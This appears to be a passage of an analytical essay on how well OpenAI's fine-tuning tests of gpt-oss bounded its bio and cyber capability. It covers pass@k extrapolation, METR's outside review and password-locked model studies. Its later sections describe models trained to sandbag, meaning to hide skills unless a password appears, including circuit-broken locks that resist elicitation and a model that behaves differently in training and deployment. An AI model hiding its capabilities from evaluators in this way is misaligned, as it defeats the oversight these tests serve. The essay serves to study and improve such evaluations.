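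*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out another drawback of filtering by success. The filter checks only whether a run found the flag, so a model may learn to imitate steps that nobody has checked. The method can still work. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used 486 successful runs to train smaller Qwen3 models, which improved by up to 11.6 percentage points. Those models may have had more left to learn than gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

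A later attacker could also fine-tune the model on outputs from a better teacher model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open model on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap between them, though in chemistry rather than cybersecurity.

The next method, which required no training, was to ask gpt-oss for several possible commands at each step and then have it pick the best. This produced only minor gains. It can help a model catch careless slips, but it helps much less when the model misjudges which approach is promising, because the same misjudgement affects both the suggestions and the choice.

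Wallace and colleagues report that neither these methods nor repeated attempts raised gpt-oss's score by more than four percentage points, and that none of them would have brought it up to o3's.

### What the agreement is worth

The similar scores rule out some ways the test could have missed capability. Reinforcement learning can stall when a model hardly ever succeeds and so gets no reward, as happened with the invented programming puzzles described earlier. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains the model on examples of success. A badly tuned training run could also hide capability, but choosing between next steps requires no training.

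A fault common to all the methods is another matter, and some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that gpt-oss has substantial hidden capability and that each of four methods has a 50% chance of missing it. If the methods fail independently, all four will miss it one time in 16. Someone who began with even odds that the capability was there should then, after four flat results, put the chance at about 6%. (This assumes that the results would certainly be flat if there were nothing to find.) Now add a 30% chance that something common to all four methods, such as a poor scaffold, hides the capability from every one of them. The chance of four misses becomes

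0.3 + 0.7 × 1/16 = 0.34

and the same person should still put the chance of hidden capability at about 26%. Trying more methods with the same weakness could never bring that figure below 23%.

OpenAI's methods had a lot in common. One team applied them to one model, with similar simple tools, and drew the training material from the same collection of challenges. The team said that collection covered cryptography well but contained no real-world zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the software's makers. If the model needed practice on realistic targets to improve further, neither reinforcement learning nor imitation would have provided it.

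OpenAI also scored the methods on the same small final test. According to the model card, OpenAI's full collection had a little over a hundred challenges, and the professional set was only part of it. If that part had 50 challenges, four percentage points would be two challenges. A test that small cannot distinguish methods that do nothing from methods that each help slightly. An attacker could also combine methods, and two gains of two points each would be enough to overtake o3 if they added up.

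Early stopping may have been another limit that the methods shared. OpenAI used Cybench scores to decide when to end training. Scores on an outside benchmark can level off while a model is still improving on the problems it trains on, as Khatri and colleagues found in mathematics. Stopping at that point is normally good practice because it prevents the model from merely memorising its training set, but a much longer run would also have been useful for measuring a worst case.

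### Repeated attempts and the estimate of 367

Attackers can also keep trying until something works. To estimate how far this would take them, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the professional scores:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^a))

Here k is the number of attempts and p is the success rate of a single attempt. The exponent a is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if later attempts add less, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to correlation between attempts. They estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%.

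They do not give the fitted values of p and a, but an invented example shows how the formula behaves. Solving it for a score of 75% gives

k = (ln 0.25 / ln(1 − p))^(1/a)

If p is 0.2, the expression in brackets is about 6.2, and everything then depends on a:

| Value of a | Score after 16 attempts | Attempts needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 7 |
| 0.4 | 49% | 96 |
| 0.31 | 41% | 362 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 1,490 |

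Setting p to 0.2 and a to just under 0.31 reproduces OpenAI's estimate of 367. Lowering a to 0.25 changes the score after 16 attempts by five points, which could easily be noise on a small test, but it quadruples the number of attempts needed. Wallace and colleagues call their estimate naive and give no margin of error.

Wallace and colleagues give the target as 75% in the text but as 50% in a figure caption, where they say that reaching it would take hundreds of attempts. They call 50% professional human level, though elsewhere they say they have no human baseline. Hundreds of attempts for 50% does not fit the same curve as 367 attempts for 75%. Under the formula, k^a must be twice as large for 75% as for 50%, because 0.25 is 0.5 squared. If 75% takes 367 attempts and a is no greater than 1, then 50% takes at most 184. With a at 0.31, it takes about 39.

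More seriously, the average hides how the challenges differ. Two imaginary models could both score about 20% with one attempt per challenge and 41% with 16. The first solves 18% of the challenges every time and has a 2% chance per attempt on each of the others, so it will reach 75% after about 59 attempts. The second succeeds on about half its attempts at 41% of the challenges and can never solve the rest, so its score will never rise above 41%. OpenAI's formula could not describe the second model, because the formula's curve always approaches 100%.

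These two models would score differently at, say, four attempts, so a full curve would tell them apart. But subtler mixtures can match at every point up to 16 attempts and still diverge afterwards. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, apart from some special cases, and that extending this range requires more attempts at each task rather than more tasks.

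One analysis used public records of 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming to test what an assessor with only 16 attempts per problem could have inferred about the failure rate over 1,000 attempts. The highest rate consistent with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the most favourable of four cases, and more than 2,600 times in the least favourable. OpenAI had 16 attempts per challenge and extrapolated to 367, so its estimate rests mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

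Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that common ways of extrapolating pass@k curves from small samples predicted poorly. This is partly because the points on a curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. They got better predictions by modelling the spread of difficulty across problems and making most of the attempts on the hardest ones. Their method still assumes that this spread has a particular shape and that each attempt starts afresh. An attacker could instead let the model learn from its failures, and might then need fewer than 367 attempts.

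The estimate is evidence against the idea that gpt-oss had reached its ceiling, even if the exact number is wrong, because an attacker can afford to keep trying. If each attempt cost $10, an invented figure but not an especially low one, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, compared with an assumed budget of perhaps seven figures. Wallace and colleagues accept that this many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example by searching open-source code for flaws. They expect the need for so many attempts to deter attackers who want to stay unnoticed on a live system.

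OpenAI estimates that an attacker of the first kind could reach 75% on these challenges, a much larger gain than the four points that the other methods added. The methods scored similarly at a fixed, small number of attempts, and the claim that none gained more than four points can hold for repeated attempts only while their number stays small. o3 would also improve with more attempts, so the 75% estimate does not show that gpt-oss would overtake it, but the comparison at pass@12 does not describe the worst case.

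### When every model scores zero

Every model, including o3, scored zero without help on the five simulated networks. The gap recovered is meaningless here because gpt-oss and its reference scored the same. A method that brought gpt-oss halfway to solving a network would also have scored zero, so these scores cannot show whether any of the training helped.

A score of zero also doesn't rule out a low success rate. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. At the usual 95% confidence level, 30 straight failures on one network are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt. A model with that rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. Failure on all five networks is stronger evidence. If the success rate were the same on each, 150 failures would put it below about 2%.

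OpenAI also tested the models with hints that gave a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies that some then succeeded. According to the model card, no model solved any network even with hints. The two documents report tests of slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference. It would be useful to know whether any model succeeded with hints, because partial success with a plan would suggest that the models lacked planning skill, and a better scaffold can supply some of that skill.

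The zeros still support OpenAI's verdict, because a model that cannot get through a simplified network alone is unlikely to remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up, which is what High requires in cybersecurity. If o3 was well below High, a modest error in estimating the ceiling of gpt-oss would not change the conclusion. The evidence for saturation is thin, but in August 2025 the cybersecurity decision depended on it less than the biology decision did.

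That margin shrank quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' capture-the-flag score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company began planning as though each new model could reach High. Open models have advanced too. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model released four months earlier on a set of 70 cyber tasks. A developer releasing weights now would have less room for error and would need a better estimate of the most capability an attacker could reach by fine-tuning.

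### Two readings of the failures

Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from the model's general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks with tools, and few were specific to security. The model misjudged the time limits on its tools and wasted time on slow commands. It had trouble with the format of tool inputs and outputs, and it made too little use of the hints on the simulated networks. It also dropped promising approaches too soon, and sometimes gave up and guessed the answer.

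OpenAI concludes that cyber training could not have been expected to help much, because the model had already been trained extensively in general tool use and a few hundred security challenges were unlikely to fix its remaining faults. If that is right, an attacker who gathered more challenges of the same kind would also gain little.

The same failures suggest that better scaffolds would help. A scaffold can run slow commands in the background, warn the model when time is short and repair badly formatted commands. It can also record abandoned approaches and send the model back to them. Someone could build all this without knowing much about security. Wallace and colleagues describe only one scaffold change in detail, choosing between several next steps, and it addresses almost none of these failures.

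Both readings could be right. More cyber training would then add little to gpt-oss's capability, while better tools would add much more. We can't tell how much more from the failure analysis, because Wallace and colleagues do not say how many challenges failed for each reason. A model that loses track of time on a challenge may also lack the skill to solve it, so helping it keep track of time might not be enough.

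The faults persisted after reinforcement learning in the same kind of terminal, where mishandling a time limit could lose the model its reward. This is some evidence that they are limits of the model. They may be hard to train away, or the training run may have been too short. But OpenAI writes in the model card that its capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds and that further scaffolding or better elicitation could raise them substantially, so the faults may instead reflect incomplete elicitation.

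## The outside review of the gpt-oss tests and what remained disputed

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its fine-tuning method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how well AI agents can hack real software. METR published its account of the review in October 2025, two months after the release, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* gives the company's side. METR's main complaint is that nobody outside OpenAI knows which scores would have stopped the release. It does not challenge the scores themselves.

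### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from the tests. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had already put through malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues then answered the reviewers' questions for an hour. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, so the reviewers' advice could still change them, but METR had to judge the outcome from the published paper.

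OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations that improved elicitation or added evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. That is enough time to repair a benchmark or add a dataset, but probably not enough for some of the work that Wallace and colleagues say might have raised the scores, such as having specialists assemble a much larger training set.

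METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or say whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask what might happen if someone with more resources than its imagined attacker improved the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily and then publishes the new weights. A novice could download that model and gain capabilities that a novice could not have trained into it.

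METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR says these terms did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material cut. The post had originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft when discussing OpenAI's criteria for High, and METR removed the comparison at OpenAI's request because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether or how OpenAI's account of those criteria changed before publication.

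### METR's urgent recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find and fix errors in published laboratory protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so METR thought it especially important in deciding whether a model counts as High. OpenAI calls ProtocolQA a required component of its assessment, so a fault in it could change the assessment's conclusion.

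METR asked OpenAI to check the test's robustness. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also confirmed that gpt-oss never refused the questions, and reran o3 with the same kind of website blocking to make the comparison fair. It then added TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not online.

METR also wanted training data that looked more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI added a set of protocols in which o3 had planted errors, but all the biology data combined raised the ProtocolQA score by less than three points. This is some evidence that such data doesn't easily raise the score, though a larger set written by experts might do better. OpenAI describes the purpose of these trials as "to confirm no harmful uplift". That may just be loose wording, but malicious fine-tuning is supposed to elicit as much uplift as possible.

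Three more of the urgent recommendations concerned how OpenAI reported its work:

- **Computing time.** METR asked for plots showing how biology and cyber scores change when the model gets more computing time per question. It credits OpenAI with doing this for one evaluation, the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI says it added plots for both fields.
- **The attacker.** METR asked what computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed for low-resource attackers. The paper's skilled attacker with a seven-figure budget puts an upper limit on what poorer attackers could do, but doesn't show how far below it they would fall. OpenAI left further cost estimates for later.
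- **Refusals.** METR wanted refusal rates from before and after training, and a way to tell refusals from a lack of ability. OpenAI published separate scores for a version with only anti-refusal training, which show how much of the later improvement came from other changes.

METR counts all five of these recommendations as implemented. The sixth was that OpenAI should set out clear criteria for High and justify including ProtocolQA. OpenAI said that ProtocolQA measures error detection, which its other benchmarks could not. OpenAI did not publish the criteria, so METR counts this recommendation as partly addressed.

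### What OpenAI declined to do

METR says OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference is probably due to the recommendation on criteria, which METR rates as partly addressed.

The model card gives only combined totals for the reviewers. It reports 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's figures. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. But METR marked only six of its own as high-urgency, so the other six high-urgency recommendations would have to come from those five. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, or another reviewer may have rated one of METR's points as more urgent than METR did.

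OpenAI explains why it declined three high-urgency recommendations. One was to use best-of-N (generating several answers and choosing the best) on every evaluation. OpenAI replied that it had done some of this elsewhere and expected little gain from rerunning everything. Wallace and colleagues report that a version of it brought minor gains on the cyber challenges. In biology, they report only majority voting on the multiple-choice test.

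Those results reveal little about ProtocolQA, where the model has to write its own diagnosis. If gpt-oss had a 28% chance of success on every question, four independent attempts would include a correct answer

1 − 0.72⁴ = 73%

of the time. The true figure would be lower, because the model surely fails some questions every time, and something still has to pick out the correct answer. Even so, there could be a sizeable gain here on a test that OpenAI requires for its verdict, and an attacker could try the technique without any further training. OpenAI's reason for leaving it out is weak.

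Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Whether keeping the test is the more cautious choice depends on how OpenAI uses it. If a model must do well on every required test to count as High, each extra test makes that rating harder to reach.

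The remaining suggestion seems to have been to score closed and open models in combination, since an attacker might put most questions to a stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only when that model refuses. The combined score would show how much gpt-oss adds. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so gpt-oss would have few gaps to fill. This is a fair answer, but it also means the tests cannot measure this plausible way of misusing an open model.

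According to METR's table, OpenAI carried out only two of the six extra evaluations METR requested. METR's post does not identify the other four, which may have been minor or may have covered skills that the published tests miss. METR received explanations for the recommendations OpenAI turned down, but OpenAI does not publish its reasons for declining the less urgent ones.

### The missing threshold

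When METR asked what would make a model High, OpenAI pointed to its holistic process. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. OpenAI did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

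Without a stated threshold, nobody can judge whether a release is safe, even with a proven limit on the capability attackers could reach. Suppose OpenAI could prove that no attacker in its threat model would get gpt-oss above 45% on ProtocolQA. If the threshold for High capability is the median expert's 42%, an attacker could reach it, which would be a strong reason to withhold the weights. If the threshold is the experts' consensus score of 54%, the model would stay at least nine points below it. More elicitation would not help anyone choose between the two thresholds.

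Whether fine-tuned gpt-oss counts as High also depends on how OpenAI combines the tests. The model far exceeded the expert baseline for long written answers about biological threats, but fell short on both protocol tests. It would be High if beating one baseline were enough, but not if a model had to beat them all. Outsiders can infer a little about the rule from o3, which OpenAI judged to be below High although METR counts it as beating three of the four baselines, so three was apparently not enough. That count depends on which baseline is used for the tacit-knowledge test, where o3 scored above an 80th-percentile expert but below the experts' consensus.

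OpenAI has published at least one of its thresholds, the 80th-percentile expert's score on TroubleshootingBench, which it treats as indicative. It does not say whether a model that crossed this threshold would be rated High or only examined more closely.

Developers have good reasons to keep some room for judgement. A threshold set on the faulty version of ProtocolQA would have been wrong for the corrected one, and OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench only after the reviewers had asked for changes. METR acknowledges that new benchmarks make it hard to keep thresholds fixed. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update them regularly but share the concrete values with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. A developer could still overrule its own threshold, but others could see that it had done so and ask why.

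### What other critics made of the tests

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, broadly approved of the process. He thought OpenAI had chosen sensible reviewers, with no sign of cherry-picking, and had presented its results fairly. But he was unsure what the reviewers thought of OpenAI's overall conclusion. METR later clarified in a post that its review had not covered the merits of releasing the weights.

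Greenblatt also had doubts about the elicitation, which he judged reasonable for a low or moderate effort without much research into drawing out biology skills. OpenAI says in the model card that it tested gpt-oss under "maximum elicitation conditions". Both descriptions have some basis, since OpenAI used its best training software but limited biology data and a simple scaffold. A more ambitious effort might have brought the model closer to High, though Greenblatt thought the existing results had not ruled out that it was already there.

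Greenblatt tentatively supported the release while estimating that it might cause about 2,000 deaths through bioterrorism. That figure is an average over all possible outcomes, most of which presumably involve no attack. Greenblatt expected larger benefits in the long run, partly because safety researchers could use the model. In an earlier post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt argued that people focused on larger dangers, such as human extinction, should not oppose releases at this level of capability, but that releasing much more capable models would do net harm. Greenblatt's criterion for supporting a release is therefore separate from OpenAI's High threshold. Someone could accept all of Greenblatt's estimates and still oppose the release because of the expected deaths.

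In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz liked the idea of applying two limits to the fine-tuned model, one on its absolute capability and one on how far it advances beyond existing open models. His approval depended on whether different results would really have stopped the release, which outsiders cannot check without knowing the thresholds.

Mowshowitz also doubted that gpt-oss added as little as OpenAI claimed, because one biology chart seemed to show a potentially substantial jump. The model is also cheaper to run than its rivals, using about 5 billion of its parameters at a time, compared with 22 billion for the Qwen model that Mowshowitz presumed OpenAI had tested. Mowshowitz was unsure how much the lower cost would matter to an attacker, but a comparison of scores doesn't account for it.

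Mowshowitz objected more broadly that other developers could train their models on gpt-oss's outputs and learn from its visible reasoning. He thought this was reason enough to call the release a huge mistake. OpenAI's test measures what an attacker could make of gpt-oss itself and does not cover what other open models might gain from it.

Mowshowitz's article also quotes two reactions that were more favourable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, seeking useful feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had declined, though he did not always follow its reasoning. He added that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, failed to do so and then quietly dropped the commitment. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, but called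 that "a very low bar".

Some users thought gpt-oss was less capable than its scores suggested. A commenter on Greenblatt's assessment argued that OpenAI had tuned it to do well on benchmarks, and that it did worse on unusual or private tests. If the same is true of biology, the scores overstate the danger. Greenblatt found this plausible but suspected that many rival open models had the same problem. Mowshowitz pointed to reports that many people were running the model with the wrong settings, which could also explain why it seemed less capable.

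### Reviewing the method and repeating the experiment

METR reviewed OpenAI's method but did not do its own fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Reviewers working this way can find a faulty benchmark, a gap in the training data or a failure to account for refusals, but they cannot tell whether another team starting from the same weights would have reached a higher score. SecureBio did test the fine-tuned model, but OpenAI had done the fine-tuning, so SecureBio's scores would not reflect any capability that OpenAI had failed to bring out.

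Anyone can download gpt-oss and try to bring out more dangerous capability, but repeating the original work exactly would be difficult. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level account of the training, to avoid instructing attackers, and did not release the fine-tuned weights. They also relied on internal software, private data and partly private tests. Casper and colleagues argue that open-weight safety research needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. They cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering dangerous training data proved ineffective, but note that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes such results hard to compare.

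OpenAI could let a trusted team use its private tests without publishing a training recipe. If the team repeated OpenAI's recipe, it would find out whether the original result was a fluke or a mistake. Using its own recipe would teach it more about how much capability an attacker could reach, because a higher score would prove that OpenAI had missed some. A similar score would make it less likely that OpenAI had missed a lot, provided the team had made a serious effort.

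No outside team appears to have published a repeat of the gpt-oss test with the same evaluations. The nearest work is *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, in which Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. This increased dangerous capabilities substantially, and more so in larger models. But they did not test gpt-oss, and removing safeguards is only the first part of what OpenAI did, so their results cannot show whether OpenAI's biology or cyber training went far enough.

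In October 2025, OpenAI relied on its worst-case estimate for gpt-oss again when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* argues that the estimate also applies to these models, because their training included no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This inference is reasonable, because an attacker would probably gain nothing by starting from the newer models. But if OpenAI underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, it has probably made the same mistake about gpt-oss-safeguard.

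## Password-locked models: testing elicitation where the ceiling is known

OpenAI's methods for improving gpt-oss in the cyber tests produced similar scores, but nobody could check whether the model could score higher, because nobody knew its ceiling. Password-locked models have a known ceiling. Researchers take a model that is good at a task and train it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the skill without the password and compare the result with the model's score when the password is included.

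Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. The Redwood Research post *Password-locked models* describes it as a way to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying".

### How the lock works

To lock a skill, researchers collect answers to the same kind of problem from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then fine-tune the strong model to give strong answers when the password is in the prompt and weak answers when it is missing. Greenblatt and colleagues used "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as their password. In most of the training examples with weak answers, they replaced the password with other text so that the model would not unlock in response to just any extra sentence.

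The locked model still scores well with the password, which proves that it has kept the skill. Assessors can therefore measure how much of the gap between its scores without and with the password they have recovered. Unlike o3's score in OpenAI's tests, the reference score comes from the same model, so an assessor who recovers only 60% of the gap has certainly missed some capability. Recovering 100% is less conclusive, because further training might make the model better than it was before it was locked.

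Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For the first three tasks, the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters. Locking, elicitation and the final test each used different problems.

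### How many demonstrations it takes

On the three tasks with long written answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that it needed more because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

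The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on GPT-4's solutions brought the locked models close to their password scores in code and mathematics. Training on demonstrations from the weaker Llama-7B raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their password scores, however many examples the team added. An assessor who plotted the score against the number of demonstrations would have seen the curve flatten and might have concluded that fine-tuning had brought out all the skill, when much of it was still hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for weapons and cyber skills, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

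Training on good demonstrations sometimes failed to recover all of the locked capability. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, training on reference explanations left the model well below the password score. Training on the strong model's explanations closed nearly all of the gap, probably because the locked model could imitate them more easily. For a similar reason, OpenAI asked gpt-oss to reword another model's solutions before training on them.

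Training on one subject also recovered skill in others. The team trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on the others. In mathematics, training on one branch or one level of difficulty unlocked the rest completely. In a model with locks on both code and mathematics, training on either one unlocked the other. Results on MMLU varied with the subject. Skills carried over even when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

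### When reinforcement learning works

Without demonstrations, an assessor can still use reinforcement learning if they can grade the model's answers. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in writing code and explaining mistakes.

Reinforcement learning worked less well in mathematics. Pythia-1B is so poor at the subject that a model imitating it almost never produces a correct solution. Models that produced random text when locked mostly could not recover at all. Reinforcement learning stalled in the same way on the invented programming puzzles described earlier, even though entering the password showed that the skill was present throughout. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often helped by giving the model enough early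 successes to learn from.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) takes this combination further, with tests in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive coding. Its method first trains the locked model on a weaker model's worked solutions, then applies reinforcement learning with the weaker model as the grader. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as recovering almost all of the hidden performance. According to the sandbagging paper's abstract, as reproduced by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, a model able to distinguish training from deployment could perform well in training and badly afterwards.

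Training on weak demonstrations alone left Greenblatt's models below their ceiling, and reinforcement learning alone sometimes failed to start. An assessor who tried each method separately could have concluded that neither was very effective.

### How the ranking of methods changes with the lock

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a benchmark in *The Elicitation Game*. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally as it answers. They also built a harder lock by combining the password with circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing.

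Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills in *The Elicitation Game*, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then ran their own comparison on eleven models with ordinary password locks, using school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on every model. Adding random noise to the weights, which some researchers had proposed as a test for hidden skills, recovered at most 3%, so an assessor who relied on noise alone would have missed the hidden skills in all eleven models.

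Le and colleagues' own form of steering recovered 94% to 101%. Ordinary steering pushes the model's internal activity in some direction by a fixed amount, whereas this version sets it to the value it has when the model answers honestly. So steering had failed earlier partly because of how people did it. But Le and colleagues measured the honest value by running the models with the password, and a real assessor would need to find some other example of honest behaviour. When they tried a version without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

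But when they added circuit-breaking, none of the methods they compared, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the model still did almost as well as before with the password.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. On one version of Mistral with an ordinary lock, showing the model five worked examples in the prompt gave 57.8% accuracy, while fine-tuning all its weights gave 28.2%. On the version with circuit-breaking added, the five examples gave 26.8% and fine-tuning gave 58.4%. An assessor who ran both methods and kept the better score would have reached about 58% on either model. An assessor who picked the better method on the first model and used only that method on the second would have got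 26.8% on the second.

The low score for fine-tuning on the ordinary lock is surprising given Le and colleagues' results. Too little data may be one reason. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison, and if they did the same here, the low score fits Greenblatt's finding that multiple-choice questions take hundreds of demonstrations. Chance also affected the score, since 28.2% is the average of five runs that typically differed from it by about 17 points. OpenAI's biology result for gpt-oss came from a single training run, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary between runs.

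The effect of fine-tuning on circuit-broken models is harder to judge. It barely worked on the model Le and colleagues built from a small version of Qwen, but it seems to have worked well on the released Mistral. The two models differ in size and family, and the locking may have been more effective in one than in the other. Niyigaba and colleagues do not report scores with the password, so it is unclear how close 58.4% is to full recovery.

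The scoring method can also make recovery look better than it is. When Le and colleagues steered a released circuit-broken model, they seemed to recover 89% of the gap if they checked only which answer letter the model gave the highest probability. The figure dropped to 35% when they also required the model to write coherent text.

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) show that these failures came from the methods. They locked three models of seven to eight billion parameters in four ways. Changing the internal activity at a single layer recovered the skill in 28 of 33 runs on the three simpler locks, with a median recovery of 96%, but failed at every layer on the fourth, circuit breaking. They then recorded the internal activity produced by a password and inserted it while the model read a prompt without one. This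 restored the full skill in every type of model they tried, including the circuit-broken ones. An assessor could not easily copy this method because it requires a password, though they found that the exact wording mattered surprisingly little.

### When methods agree below the ceiling

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of misleading agreement. One team prepared five models and locked some of them. A second team had to work out which models had been locked, and on which tests. One of the locked models, Oak, was based on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The lock hid its skill on only one test, a set of hacking challenges called InterCode CTF.

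| Method | Change in Oak's score on the hacking challenges |
|---|---|
| Anti-refusal training | no gain |
| Training on other tasks | no gain |
| Giving the password | +13 points |
| Training on one solved hacking challenge | about +35 points |

During the game, the second team saw only the first two results and judged that Oak had no hidden capabilities. It ran out of time to set up training on hacking challenges, and Taylor and colleagues obtained the last result afterwards.

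Neither of the two failed methods trained Oak on the task it was hiding. Oak's other tasks weren't locked, so training on them probably had no lock to undo. Another locked model, Cedar, hid its skills on many tests, and training it on almost any one of them raised its scores on the others. An assessor who had tested cross-task training on Cedar would have had good reason to trust the method, but it would then have failed on Oak.

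Anti-refusal training has a similarly mixed record. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, in which this training recovered hidden skills, but they point out that those studies often used training data much closer to the final test. An anti-refusal step on general harmful requests, like the one OpenAI used at the start of its work on gpt-oss, may therefore reveal little about specialised skills.

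OpenAI's cyber methods at least trained gpt-oss on the right kind of task, but their weakness was the quality of the demonstrations. In that respect they resemble Greenblatt's experiment with Llama-7B, where the score levelled off too early, more than Oak's case, where the score never changed.

Oak's results also show that the password score is not always a ceiling. Training on one solved challenge recovered about 270% of the gap (35/13). When locked, Oak often failed because it got its tool commands wrong, and the solved example may have taught it to use the tools better than it ever had. The same kind of training sometimes raised unlocked models' scores by 10 points on other tests. An assessor could therefore match the password score and still fall well short of what an attacker could reach.

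Finke and colleagues provide a second case, in which the methods had less in common. Their model looked for security flaws in short pieces of code. Unlocked, it found 71.2% of the harder flaws, and with a password lock it found 0.7%. They tried six ways of recovering the skill:

| Method | Harder flaws found | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to the weights | 3.3% | 4% |
| One worked example in the prompt | 13.7% | 18% |
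| Training on ordinary chat | 31.4% | 44% |
| Ten rounds of questions from another model | 39.2% | 55% |
| Training on chat in the style of a pirate | 41.8% | 58% |
| Training on a weaker model's answers to the task | 61.4% | 86% |

(The last column uses the unlocked model's score in place of the password score, which Finke and colleagues do not report.)

Three of the methods produced scores within about ten points of each other, and one of these involved no training. Someone who had tried only those three might have estimated the model's limit at around 40%, when it was at least 71%.

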